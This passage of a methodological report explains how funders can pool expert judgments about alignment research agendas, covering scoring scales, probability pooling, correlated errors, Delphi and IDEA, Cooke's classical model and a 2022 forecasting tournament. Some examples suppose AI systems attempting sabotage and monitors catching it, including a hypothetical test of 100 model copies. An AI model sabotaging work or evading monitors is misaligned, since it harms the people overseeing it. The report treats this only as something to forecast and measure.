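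A harsh or lenient expert doesn't change the order of the means if every expert scores every agenda. If Expert 3 took ten points off each score, every mean would fall by two, but the medians would become 50, 45 and 40, and X would overtake Y. Experts often score only the agendas they know, and then leniency distorts the means too. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, give the example of one reviewer who never scores below 0.6 and another who never scores above 0.4. If each reviews a different paper, the lenient reviewer's paper always gets the higher score.

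A common correction, which *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) tests in simulations, is to subtract each expert's mean from their scores and divide by their standard deviation. In the table, this puts Z first and X last. It also discards information, because Experts 1 and 2 may have meant that X is far better than the rest. An expert who scored only strong agendas also ends up with the same average as one who scored only weak ones. The correction is noisy when each expert gives few scores. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, program chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, who tried it and found it "significantly harmful".

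Wang and Shah proved that an expert's scores can hold useful information beyond their order, although many researchers conclude that only the order can be trusted. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two papers, assigned at random, and each reviewer may use any scale that gives better papers higher scores. Picking the higher-scored paper with a probability that starts at one half and rises with the gap between the scores is guaranteed to beat a coin toss, whereas always picking that paper is not. The proof sets no minimum on the improvement, so it justifies keeping the raw scores more than it justifies choosing grants this way. Organisers can do more by fixing and describing the ends of the scale, as swing weights also require, to prevent experts from using it differently.

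### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

Asking for rankings avoids the problem of personal scales but creates another. Suppose three experts rank the agendas as follows:

- Expert 1: X, Y, Z
- Expert 2: Y, Z, X
- Expert 3: Z, X, Y

Suppose two of three experts prefer agenda X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which the majority's preferences are circular even though each expert's ranking is consistent. If a committee votes between two agendas and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes determines the result.

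Kenneth Arrow showed that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. With more than two options, no rule for combining individual rankings can meet all five conditions set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). Such a rule would have to accept any combination of rankings, always produce an overall ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and not simply follow one person. It would also have to order any two options based only on how people rank those two.

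An organiser can still produce a group ranking that isn't arbitrary by giving up one of the conditions. Rank points (also called the Borda count) don't meet the last condition, and experts can manipulate the result. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, one voter ranks four options A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place down to one for last, B beats A by 11 to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, A wins by 10 to 9, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. An expert who works on agenda A could do the same. Rather than rely on experts' honesty, a funder can recompute the result without their ratings of their own agendas and close rivals.

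Cycles also can't occur among an odd number of experts if the agendas can be placed on a line, such as from quick practical work to slow theory, and each expert likes an agenda less the further it is from their ideal point. The majority's first choice is then the median expert's favorite agenda.

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. If experts grade each agenda instead, ordering the agendas by median grade meets suitably restated versions of all five conditions. This depends on the experts meaning roughly the same thing by "good". If each expert has their own threshold for "good", the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a closely related theorem applies. Probabilities are easier to compare across experts, because 10% can mean the same thing to all of them.

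### Average first or multiply first

Suppose two experts rate an agenda's importance and tractability from 1 to 5, on scales defined well enough for multiplication to make sense. One answers (5, 1) and the other (1, 5). The means are 3 and 3, so the product of the means is 9. But each expert's own product is 5, so the mean of the products is also 5. The difference is the covariance of the two ratings:

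$$\overline{xy} = \bar{x}\,\bar{y} + \operatorname{cov}(x,y) = 9 - 4 = 5.$$

If one of the experts is right about both quantities, the answer is 5 whichever expert it is, and both would reject 9. If instead both experts are making unrelated errors, it is better to average each quantity before multiplying, because some of the error cancels. When a survey publishes only the mean for each question, readers can only multiply the means.

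The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose one expert gives an agenda a 90% chance of finding the right training objective and a 10% chance of producing a system that pursues it, and the other expert gives the reverse. Both consider the two steps independent, so both put the chance of full success at 9%. But averaging their probabilities for each step and then multiplying the averages gives 25%. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), report a theorem that averaging two experts' probabilities preserves their judgment that two events are independent only if one expert gets all the weight, or if they agree on the chance of one of the events. It is therefore safer to have each expert work out the chance of full success and then pool those answers.

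### Two ways to pool probabilities

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

$$P_{\text{lin}} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i .$$

The other main method converts each probability to odds, takes their weighted geometric mean and converts the result back:

$$\frac{P_{\text{geo}}}{1-P_{\text{geo}}} = \prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}.$$

The weights add up to 1. They can be equal, as they are below, or depend on how well each expert does on questions with known answers.

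If one expert gives an agenda a 1% chance of success and another gives it 50%, the linear pool is 25.5%. The odds are 1/99 and 1, and their geometric mean is about 0.10, so the geometric pool is about 9%. A grant that costs 15 and would be worth 100 if the agenda succeeded is worth making at 25.5% but not at 9%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead of 1%, the linear pool falls only to 25.1%, while the geometric pool falls to 3%.

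Each method has a formal property that the other lacks. Under the linear pool, the pooled chance of an event depends only on the chances that experts give to that event, whereas under the geometric pool it can also depend on how the alternatives are divided. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, two forecasters both give a 50% chance of no rain, but one thinks heavy rain is twice as likely as light rain and the other thinks the opposite. Geometric pooling over "rain" and "no rain" gives a 50% chance of no rain, but pooling over all three outcomes gives about 51%. An organiser who splits an agenda's success into "soon" and "later" could shift the pooled chance of failure in the same way.

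The geometric pool has the advantage when new evidence arrives, because it gives the same answer whether the organiser pools before or after updating. Suppose both experts consider a new result ten times as likely if the agenda works as if it doesn't. Their probabilities rise from 1% and 50% to 9% and 91%, and the geometric pool is 50% in either order. The linear pool is 77% if the organiser pools first, but 50% if the experts update first. *Opinion Pooling* also gives a defence of the linear pool on this point. The optimist found the result less surprising than the pessimist did, and so arguably deserves more weight afterwards. If both experts gave the result a 50% chance if the agenda works and a 5% chance if it doesn't, the optimist's weight rises to 83%, and the linear pool is 77% in either order.

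*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites the general result that no formula has both properties unless it lets one expert decide everything. It also objects to the whole test, on the grounds that a pooled probability is nobody's belief and so need not behave like one.

The choice of method should depend on why the experts disagree. If one of them has the right model and the funder cannot tell which, the linear pool is correct, since it averages over the two possibilities. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses such a case to argue for averaging probabilities. If each expert holds some real evidence, the geometric pool makes better use of an informed expert's 0.1%, though a single careless answer of zero would make the pooled probability zero. Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared the methods using forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical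 questions, and found that the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the plain average or the median. Those questions soon had known answers, unlike most questions about alignment agendas.

### When to make the pooled estimate more extreme

Elkin and Pettigrew describe a doctor who is 97% sure that a dose is right and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure. The doctor should probably become more confident, but either method of pooling their probabilities gives a figure below 97%. Extremizing corrects this by pushing the pooled probability towards 0 or 1, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1.

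In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Jonathan Baron and colleagues give random error as one reason to do so. Someone whose true opinion is 98% has much more room to err downwards than upwards, so errors pull a plain average towards 50%. They don't pull the median this way, and arguably don't pull the average of log odds this way either.

A second reason is that experts may know different things. Suppose that 10% of agendas like this one succeed, and that two experts have each seen a finding that multiplies the odds of success by four, so each says 31%. If they saw the same finding, 31% is already right. If they saw different findings, someone who knew both would say 64%. Squaring the odds, which moves forecasts away from one half, would wrongly lower 31% to 16%. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* therefore recommends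 moving away from the base rate instead. Even then, making the average more extreme is not always better. On several public data sets, the paper's method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases.

*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that analysts usually choose how much to extremize by testing on past forecasts. Alignment agendas have few such forecasts and no agreed base rate, and much of the evidence is public, so a sensible default is not to extremize unless the experts hold separate unpublished results.

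### Why thirty experts may count as three

Experts with the same training, employers and reading tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of $k$ experts has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. The sum of the errors has variance $k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2$, so their mean has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{e}) = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right].$$

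The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first does not. The panel is as good as $k/[1+(k-1)\rho]$ independent experts, a number that never exceeds $1/\rho$. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed how low such limits can be. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Their random noise still averages out, so the group looks precise but remains almost as biased as one member.

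Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, looked for shared errors in 28 real panels by checking whether experts' middle estimates fell above or below the true values. In a nuclear safety study of how released material disperses, the directions of eight experts' errors had an average correlation of 0.55. All eight erred in the same direction on 10 of 23 questions, too low on eight and too high on two. Had they erred independently, with the same individual tendencies, all eight would have been too low on fewer than one question. If the sizes of their errors were as strongly correlated as the directions, the panel was equivalent to 1.6 independent experts. Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of the panels. Panels with more test questions tended to show clearer dependence, so the shorter tests may have missed dependence in some panels.

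Recruiting different kinds of experts helps more than recruiting more of the same kind. If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, thirty experts are worth 3.1 independent ones, and three hundred are worth only 3.3. Two groups of fifteen are worth 5.8 if errors have that correlation within each group but are uncorrelated between groups. An alignment funder could recruit critics of the field and specialists in security or verification, provided they know enough to judge the research agendas.

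Using AI models as judges does not avoid the problem of shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would, and that changing the model family or prompt did not eliminate these errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that more capable models make more correlated errors.

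Agreement between two panels does not rule out a shared error either. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) simulates conference reviewing and finds that extra reviews make decisions more reliable. But its model counts any taste that all reviewers share as quality, because the experiments it is based on measured only how far reviewers agree.

### Delphi and IDEA

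Structured group procedures try to let experts learn from each other without deferring to the most senior or talkative person. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the 1950s and 1960s. A typical study runs as follows:

1. The organiser recruits a panel and sends everyone the same questions.
2. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons.
3. The organiser circulates the median, the spread and the reasons without names, often asking people with unusual answers to explain them.
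4. The experts answer again, and may keep or change their estimates.
5. The organiser repeats the last two steps until the answers settle, usually after two or three rounds, and reports the final median or mean with its spread.

The IDEA protocol combines parts of Delphi with direct discussion. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, gives instructions for using it.

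1. Investigate: experts study the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. When the question is about a quantity, they also state how confident they are that the truth lies within their range.
2. Discuss: a facilitator shows everyone's answers under code names. The group compares evidence, looks for reasons why estimates might be wrong and clears up differences in how people read the question.
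3. Estimate: each expert privately answers again.
4. Aggregate: the organiser combines the second answers mathematically.

The SHELF procedure, unlike IDEA, requires the experts to agree on one probability distribution, which should represent what an impartial observer of their discussion would believe. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) tried this with three experts. The distributions they agreed on differed slightly more from their individual ones than the mathematical pools did.

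### Accuracy or mere agreement

In a 1999 review of the Delphi experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright compared Delphi with simply averaging the answers of people who had not interacted. Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found that pooled answers almost always beat individual ones, and that answers improved further after the discussion round. The discussion helped remove ambiguity from the questions, but some of the improvement could come from answering a second time.

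A group can also come to agree more without becoming more accurate. In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students answer factual questions about Switzerland five times. Some of the students saw other people's estimates between rounds. Their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average got no closer to the truth. These students saw only numbers, whereas Delphi and IDEA participants also exchange reasons. Showing experts the current average without the arguments behind it is closer to Lorenz's experiment than to Delphi or IDEA.

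Suppose a discussion raises the correlation between ten experts' errors from 0.2 to 0.6. By the variance formula, the variance of their average rises from 0.28 to 0.64 times that of a single expert's error, so the average improves only if the discussion also cuts the individual error variance by more than 56%. A narrower spread in the second round is therefore poor evidence that the average has improved, and organisers should keep the first-round answers for comparison.

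### Reporting disagreement

An average estimate of 31% could come from ten experts who all say 31%, or from five who say 2% and five who say 60%. In the second case, none of the experts believes the average, and finding out why the two groups disagree may be more useful than giving the agenda a grant.

Experts sometimes give an agenda different chances of success only because they disagree about the threat model. Suppose two experts agree that an agenda has a 40% chance of success if the main danger comes from training on long tasks, and 2% otherwise. One gives that threat model a probability of 10% and the other gives it 90%. Their overall estimates are about 6% and 36%, and the average of 21% hides their agreement about the agenda. Asking for estimates under each threat model would reveal this agreement, and would show the funder that research on the threat could resolve the disagreement.

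Elkin and Pettigrew discuss pooling to a range instead of a point, so that estimates of 20% and 40% become "20% to 40%". This keeps the disagreement visible, but one outlying answer can widen the range, and adding experts can never narrow it. A plot of the individual answers is more informative. It should come with the number of experts, their main reasons and their ties to the agendas. The organiser should also publish each person's full set of answers without names, so that readers can check whether multiplying each expert's answers together before pooling changes the ranking. The linear and geometric pools may fall on opposite sides of the threshold at which a grant becomes worthwhile, as 25.5% and 9% do when the threshold is 15%. The report should then give both figures and explain which view of the disagreement supports each.

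## Weighting experts by calibration, tested on past panels

Both ways of pooling probabilities need a weight for each expert. The weights can be equal, which requires no evidence about the experts, or based on their performance on calibration questions. These questions come from the experts' own field and have answers that the organisers know or will soon learn. The best-studied version of performance weighting is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. It tests whether experts are as uncertain as they should be, and gives no weight to seniority or publications.

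### How the classical model works

Experts answer questions about quantities. Some are calibration questions, and the rest are target questions, which the funder needs answered. For each quantity, the expert gives a 5% quantile (the truth has a 5% chance of being lower), a median, and a 95% quantile (the truth has a 5% chance of being higher). Someone forecasting the share of sabotage attempts that a monitor will catch might answer 20%, 55% and 85%.

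These three numbers cut the possible values into four intervals, with probabilities $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. Over many questions, the true values should land in the four intervals in roughly those proportions. If they land in proportions $s$ over $N$ questions, the discrepancy and the calibration score are

$$I(s,p) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}, \qquad C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\,I(s,p)\right),$$

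where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is a p-value. It gives the approximate chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Here are two invented experts who each answer ten questions:

| | First expert | Second expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 4, 1, 2, 3 |
| True values inside the 90% interval | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
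| $I(s,p)$ | 0.044 | 1.057 |
| $2N\,I(s,p)$ | 0.89 | 21.1 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0001 |

Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that the best possible calibration score on ten questions is 0.83. With that few, a perfect match would put half a true value in each outer interval, which is impossible, so a score of 1 takes at least 20 questions.

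An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide intervals, so the model also has an information score. It measures how far the expert's distribution departs from one that treats all values in the range as equally likely:

$$\text{Inf} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_{jk}},$$

where $r_{jk}$ is the share of question $j$'s range that the expert's interval $k$ covers. The range runs from the lowest to the highest value that anyone on the panel gave (or to the true value, if it lies outside), plus a margin of usually 10% at each end. On a range from 0 to 100, the answers 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 49, 50 and 51 score 3.20. Making the interval 20 times narrower raises the score less than sixfold.

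An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, unless the calibration score is below a cut-off $\alpha$:

$$w_e \propto C_e \times \text{Inf}_e \ \text{ if } C_e \ge \alpha, \qquad w_e = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose one expert always gives intervals like 30, 50, 70 and a second always gives intervals like 49, 50, 51. The products of their calibration and information scores are 0.46 and 0.0003, so the second expert would get 0.07% of the weight even without a cut-off. To get equal weight, the second expert would need an information score of about 4,600, which would require intervals more than $10^{2000}$ times narrower than the range. Cooke intended calibration to outweigh information in this way. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) reports that information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of less than three, while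 calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

The cut-off ensures that experts can maximise their expected long-run score only by stating what they believe. The theory requires a positive cut-off but does not specify its value. An analyst can fix it in advance at 0.01 or 0.05, or set it so low that every expert keeps some weight. In the "optimised" version, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off and keeps the one that gives the pooled distribution the best score on the calibration questions. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

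The last step is to combine the experts' full distributions in a linear pool. Averaging their quantiles instead works badly. If one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the quantiles gives 5 to 6, a range both experts consider very unlikely. The linear pool keeps both possibilities. When 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella, their medians averaged 533. The true number was 200, and the medians of the pooled distributions were close to it with either equal or performance weights.

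### What ten questions can and cannot show

Ten questions reveal only large differences in calibration between experts. An expert whose 90% intervals contain six of ten true values, with the other four split evenly above and below, still gets a calibration score of 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Small differences in performance can also change the score substantially. In a 13-question study by Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, one more true value outside an expert's intervals was enough to lower the score from 0.93 to 0.53.

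Hanea and Nane describe two experts with identical answers, except that one had four medians exactly right. An exact hit counts as falling below the median, so this expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83. They conclude that analysts should not attach much importance to differences between scores above 0.05. But the weights are proportional to the scores, so the expert with the four exact medians would get about half the other's weight.

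The score also assumes that the questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, a paper from October 2026, proposes a correction for questions that are not. Suppose ten related questions carry only as much information as five independent ones. Replacing $N=10$ with $N=5$ raises the second invented expert's calibration score from 0.0001 to 0.014, which reduces the ratio of the first expert's score to the second's from more than 8,000 to 65.

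A well-calibrated expert can also be worse than a poorly calibrated one at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Cooke's *Response to discussants* (2008) compares two imaginary weather forecasters who each give probabilities from 5% to 95% for 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. With the second, it never rains on the days given less than 50% and always rains on the others. The second does better on a standard score for individual forecasts, which Cooke takes as a reason not to weight experts by such scores. But someone who only wants to know whether to expect rain would never be wrong with the second forecaster, and would be wrong on 250 days with the first. A funder choosing the better of two agendas may be in the same position.

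### The record of past panels

The TU Delft database contains 45 professional studies completed by 2006, on subjects such as nuclear accidents and volcanoes. It includes the experts' answers to calibration questions and the true values. Later studies follow a more uniform design. Individual experts did poorly in both periods. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in the earlier studies had calibration scores below 0.05. For the later studies, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports that only 133 of 516 experts reached 0.05.

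Pooling corrects much of the poor calibration of individual experts, whatever the weights. Hanea and Nane scored 222 pooled distributions from 74 studies, a third of them with equal weights, and only 6.7% had a calibration score below 0.05. Performance weighting is therefore justified only if it improves on a pool that is usually acceptable already.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, measured this in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They first compared the two kinds of pool in-sample, on the same questions used to set the weights, which favours performance weighting. They then cross-validated, using 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test the pools, and repeated this for every possible split. With ten questions, there are 45 such splits. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without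 uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the cross-validation to 49 studies.

| Test | Studies in which performance weighting scored higher | Typical ratio of its score to that of equal weighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-sample, 33 studies | 32 | 3.4 |
| Cross-validated, 33 studies | 26 | 1.4 |
| Cross-validated, 49 studies | 42 | 1.6 |

The score is the product of calibration and information, and the performance-weighted pools' whole advantage comes from information. In the 49 studies, they had the lower average calibration score on the test questions, 0.43 against 0.54, but scored higher overall because their distributions were much narrower. Doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% interval.

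Testing on so few questions makes narrow intervals look better than they are. On two test questions, a perfectly calibrated pool would get an average calibration score of 0.56. A pool whose "90%" intervals caught only 70% of true values would still average 0.40. If it were also twice as informative, it would outscore the calibrated pool by a ratio of 1.4, despite being clearly overconfident. However, Colson and Cooke found that performance weighting stayed ahead with larger test sets. With half the questions held back for testing, it scored higher in 22 of the 33 studies, with a typical ratio of 1.3.

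Eight of the 33 studies concerned the effectiveness of grants, most of them for enrolling children in health insurance. Performance weighting outperformed equal weighting under cross-validation in all eight, with ratios from 1.3 to 1.8. This is encouraging for funders, although the panels had only four to seven experts and the test used calibration questions, not the grants' eventual effects. The Nebraska study shows how noisy a single ratio is. It was the only one of the 33 in which equal weighting did better in-sample, yet performance weighting did better under cross-validation, with a ratio of 1.7.

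The method failed badly in a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, where equal weighting did better at every size of test set. The best predictor of success was the best expert's calibration. The number of experts and the number of questions made little difference. Among the 49 studies, the typical ratio was 2.1 where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 in the rest. Weighting cannot help when nobody on the panel does well. In a study of antibiotic resistance in Spain, the calibration score was about 0.00001 with equal weights and 0.00004 with performance weights.

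For point estimates, asking experts for distributions matters more than how those distributions are weighted. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as those from the median of the performance-weighted pool, and 1.46 times as large as those from the median of the equally weighted pool. Performance weighting therefore gave errors only about 12% smaller than equal weighting did, even on the questions used to set the weights.

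### Clemen's objection

The decision analyst Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the advantage holds on new questions. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) left out one calibration question at a time, recomputed the weights from the others and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, but it would do at least that well by chance about one time in five. Clemen also questioned whether the model rewards honesty on each question, since it guarantees this only for the whole set in the long run.

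Cooke checked half of these numbers and confirmed them, but replied that the test is biased. Leaving out a question raises the weight of experts who answered it badly, and the pool must then predict that question. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that lands heads in five of ten tosses. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other 20%, so they earn equal weights and the pool gives heads 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives the missing tail only 32%. The same happens whichever toss is left out, so over all ten the test understates the pool's likelihood by a factor of nearly 90.

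Cooke's own test avoided this by splitting each study's questions in half, then using each half to set the weights and the other to test them. Across 13 studies with at least 16 questions each, performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, the probability of 20 or more wins would be about 0.5%. Cooke gives 0.12%, but that is the probability of 21 or more. The two comparisons from each study share the same experts, so even 0.5% is somewhat too low.

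Other early, smaller tests gave mixed results. Lin and Cheng also left out one question at a time, and found a significant advantage across a set of 28 studies but none across a set of 40. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the questions in 62 studies, and performance weighting did better in 45. Clemen was right that in-sample results exaggerate the advantage of performance weighting, but the later evidence suggests it probably has some advantage. However, Cooke or one of his co-authors took part in most of the favourable tests.

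### Are the differences between experts real?

Performance weighting makes sense only if the experts who score well are better, not just luckier. Cooke and colleagues tested this by comparing the scores of real panels with those of scrambled ones. For each question, they randomly assigned the panel's answers to imaginary experts, which removed any lasting difference between people. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of 49 studies.

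If the differences between experts were only luck, a real panel's average calibration score should exceed the scores of 95% of its scrambled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The researchers estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

They also argue that this result counts against equal weighting, because equal weighting would be at least as good only if experts did not really differ. That does not follow, because experts can differ while ten questions measure the difference so poorly that weights based on them do more harm than good. Dawes defended weighting criteria equally on similar grounds. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, eight experts got some weight on at least one training set of 13 questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on which 13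 questions were used.

### When the gain justifies the effort

Hemming and colleagues applied the classical model to 58 experts in eight groups who had forecast 13 monitoring results from the Great Barrier Reef. Only 23 had calibration scores of 0.05 or more. Optimised performance weights left the groups' typical calibration score unchanged at 0.36 and narrowed their intervals by about a tenth of the range of answers. Some groups' best estimates became worse than those of the middle-ranked individual. The test was in-sample, so it may overstate even this modest gain.

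Hemming and colleagues conclude that weighting experts by calibration is not guaranteed to improve judgments, and that whether it is worth the cost depends on the decision. Two earlier studies of invasive species in the Great Lakes could justify the cost because the fisheries were extremely valuable and mismanagement might have led to lawsuits. When money is short, Hemming and colleagues consider equal weighting an effective alternative, and better than picking a single expert with good credentials.

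*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (July 2026) applies Cooke's weights to panels of language models. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, but became fragile when unreliable ones joined. If human panels behave similarly, calibration questions are most useful when a funder invites many people of unknown reliability, and least useful for a small panel of proven forecasters.

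The main costs are skilled labour and the experts' time. An analyst has to write the questions, explain the method and often interview each expert separately. Cooke originally advised asking eight to ten calibration questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for studies with up to 35 target questions and a workshop of at least a day. The expense would be hard to justify for a $50,000 grant, but small for a programme that will distribute $50 million based on the same experts' ratings.

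### Calibration questions for alignment

An organiser could take calibration questions for alignment from several sources:

| Source of the answer | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced experiment | By how many percentage points will debate improve judges' accuracy in a named team's next experiment? | People close to the team may know early results |
| Evaluation of a coming model | What share of sabotage attempts will a specified monitor catch on a developer's next model, with a false alarm rate of 1%? | The developer may change or drop the test |
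| Replication | What fraction of a published interpretability effect will remain when another team tests a different model? | The funder may have to pay for the replication |
| Unpublished measurement | How much extra computing did a named safety training method need? | Insiders may already know |
| Past grants | What share of a programme's grants from two years ago met their stated goals? | Somebody has to judge what counts as success |

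All of these ask for quantities, but many surveys ask for the chance that an agenda will succeed. The classical model in its usual form cannot score such answers. Hanea and Nane note that a version for yes-or-no events exists, but it has seen little use and needs many more questions. They also advise against mixing the two kinds of question. Questions about small counts, such as "How many of four laboratories will adopt this method?", also work poorly because an expert who expects zero cannot give three different quantiles.

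Calibration questions should resemble the target questions in both subject and form. Hanea and Nane prefer forecasts from the same domain, and treat past results from a neighbouring field as a last resort. If the target questions are about how a method will perform on much stronger models, the calibration questions should cover results on models stronger than those the experts have seen. A question about last year's benchmark scores mainly tests memory. The calibration questions should also cover several models and benchmarks, so that a single surprise doesn't spoil an expert's whole score.

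The choice of questions also determines whose judgment counts. Most results that arrive within months are experimental, so researchers who run experiments have an advantage over those who study threat models or argue that current experiments are uninformative. An optimised cut-off could then give no weight to the critics whom an organiser recruited to reduce shared errors, or give all the weight to one person who works on a competing agenda. A low cut-off reduces both risks. Separate weights for each subject would also help, but each subject would need its own questions.

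Few people are qualified to check questions about alignment. Hemming and colleagues want at least two people who know the field to review the questions, and those reviewers cannot then serve on the panel. The researchers struggled to find questions that would resolve within three to six months even for the Great Barrier Reef, which is extensively monitored. Alignment research produces results faster, but accuracy over months may not carry over to judgments about decades.

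### When the target question never resolves

Funders ultimately want to know whether an agenda will reduce the risk from advanced AI, but they may never get a clear answer. If no catastrophe happens, people will disagree about whether the agenda helped, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the funding.

The classical model does not need the target questions to resolve. In most of its applications they don't resolve in time to be useful, which is why the organisers consult experts at all. But the questions must have definite answers in principle. Cooke and colleagues recommend describing an experiment that someone could run if cost and practicality were no obstacle. For an alignment agenda, this might be:

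*A developer trains 100 copies of a system that can do a month of skilled research alone, 50 of them with the agenda's method. All copies get the same opportunities for sabotage. By how many percentage points does the method lower the share of copies that take one?*

An expert can give three quantiles for this, and results from smaller versions of the experiment make natural calibration questions. To estimate the resulting reduction in risk, the funder also needs to know whether developers would adopt the method, whether behaviour in such a test predicts behaviour in the real world, and which threat model is right. Experts disagree most about the last two, and no available calibration question can test who is right. A good record on the experimental questions is a reason to give an expert more weight on the experimental part of the problem. For the rest, a funder has no measured basis for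 unequal weights, and should weight experts equally and show the results under each threat model separately.

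## Forecasting tournaments and long-range questions

Calibration questions show which experts to trust about experiments that produce results within months. A funder would like to use the same track record to judge forecasts for 2050 or 2100, where experts disagree most. Researchers can partly test whether this works by asking the same people both kinds of question and waiting for results. The best-known attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022.

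### The tournament of 2022

The 169 participants included experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. The rest were superforecasters, who had been among the most accurate people in earlier tournaments, on questions that resolved within about two years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a process with four stages:

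1. Everyone forecast alone.
2. Experts discussed the questions with other experts, and superforecasters with other superforecasters.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that each contained both kinds of people.
4. Each team read another team's forecasts and reasons, and its members could update one last time.

In 2022, the organisers could not check forecasts about 2100, so they gave prizes for accurate short-range forecasts, persuasive written reasons, and correct predictions of other participants' forecasts.

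The median expert's final forecast was a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the two groups disagreed most about AI, and few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only on long-range questions, and overestimated how worried others were. The format may also have contributed, since 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and one participant recalled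 usually waiting more than a week for replies to written comments.

Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the organiser asks for them. In a parallel survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. Experts are probably less affected by the format, but nobody had tested that, so an organiser who needs small probabilities should try both formats.

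### Accuracy after three years

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. For four AI benchmarks among them, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
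| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
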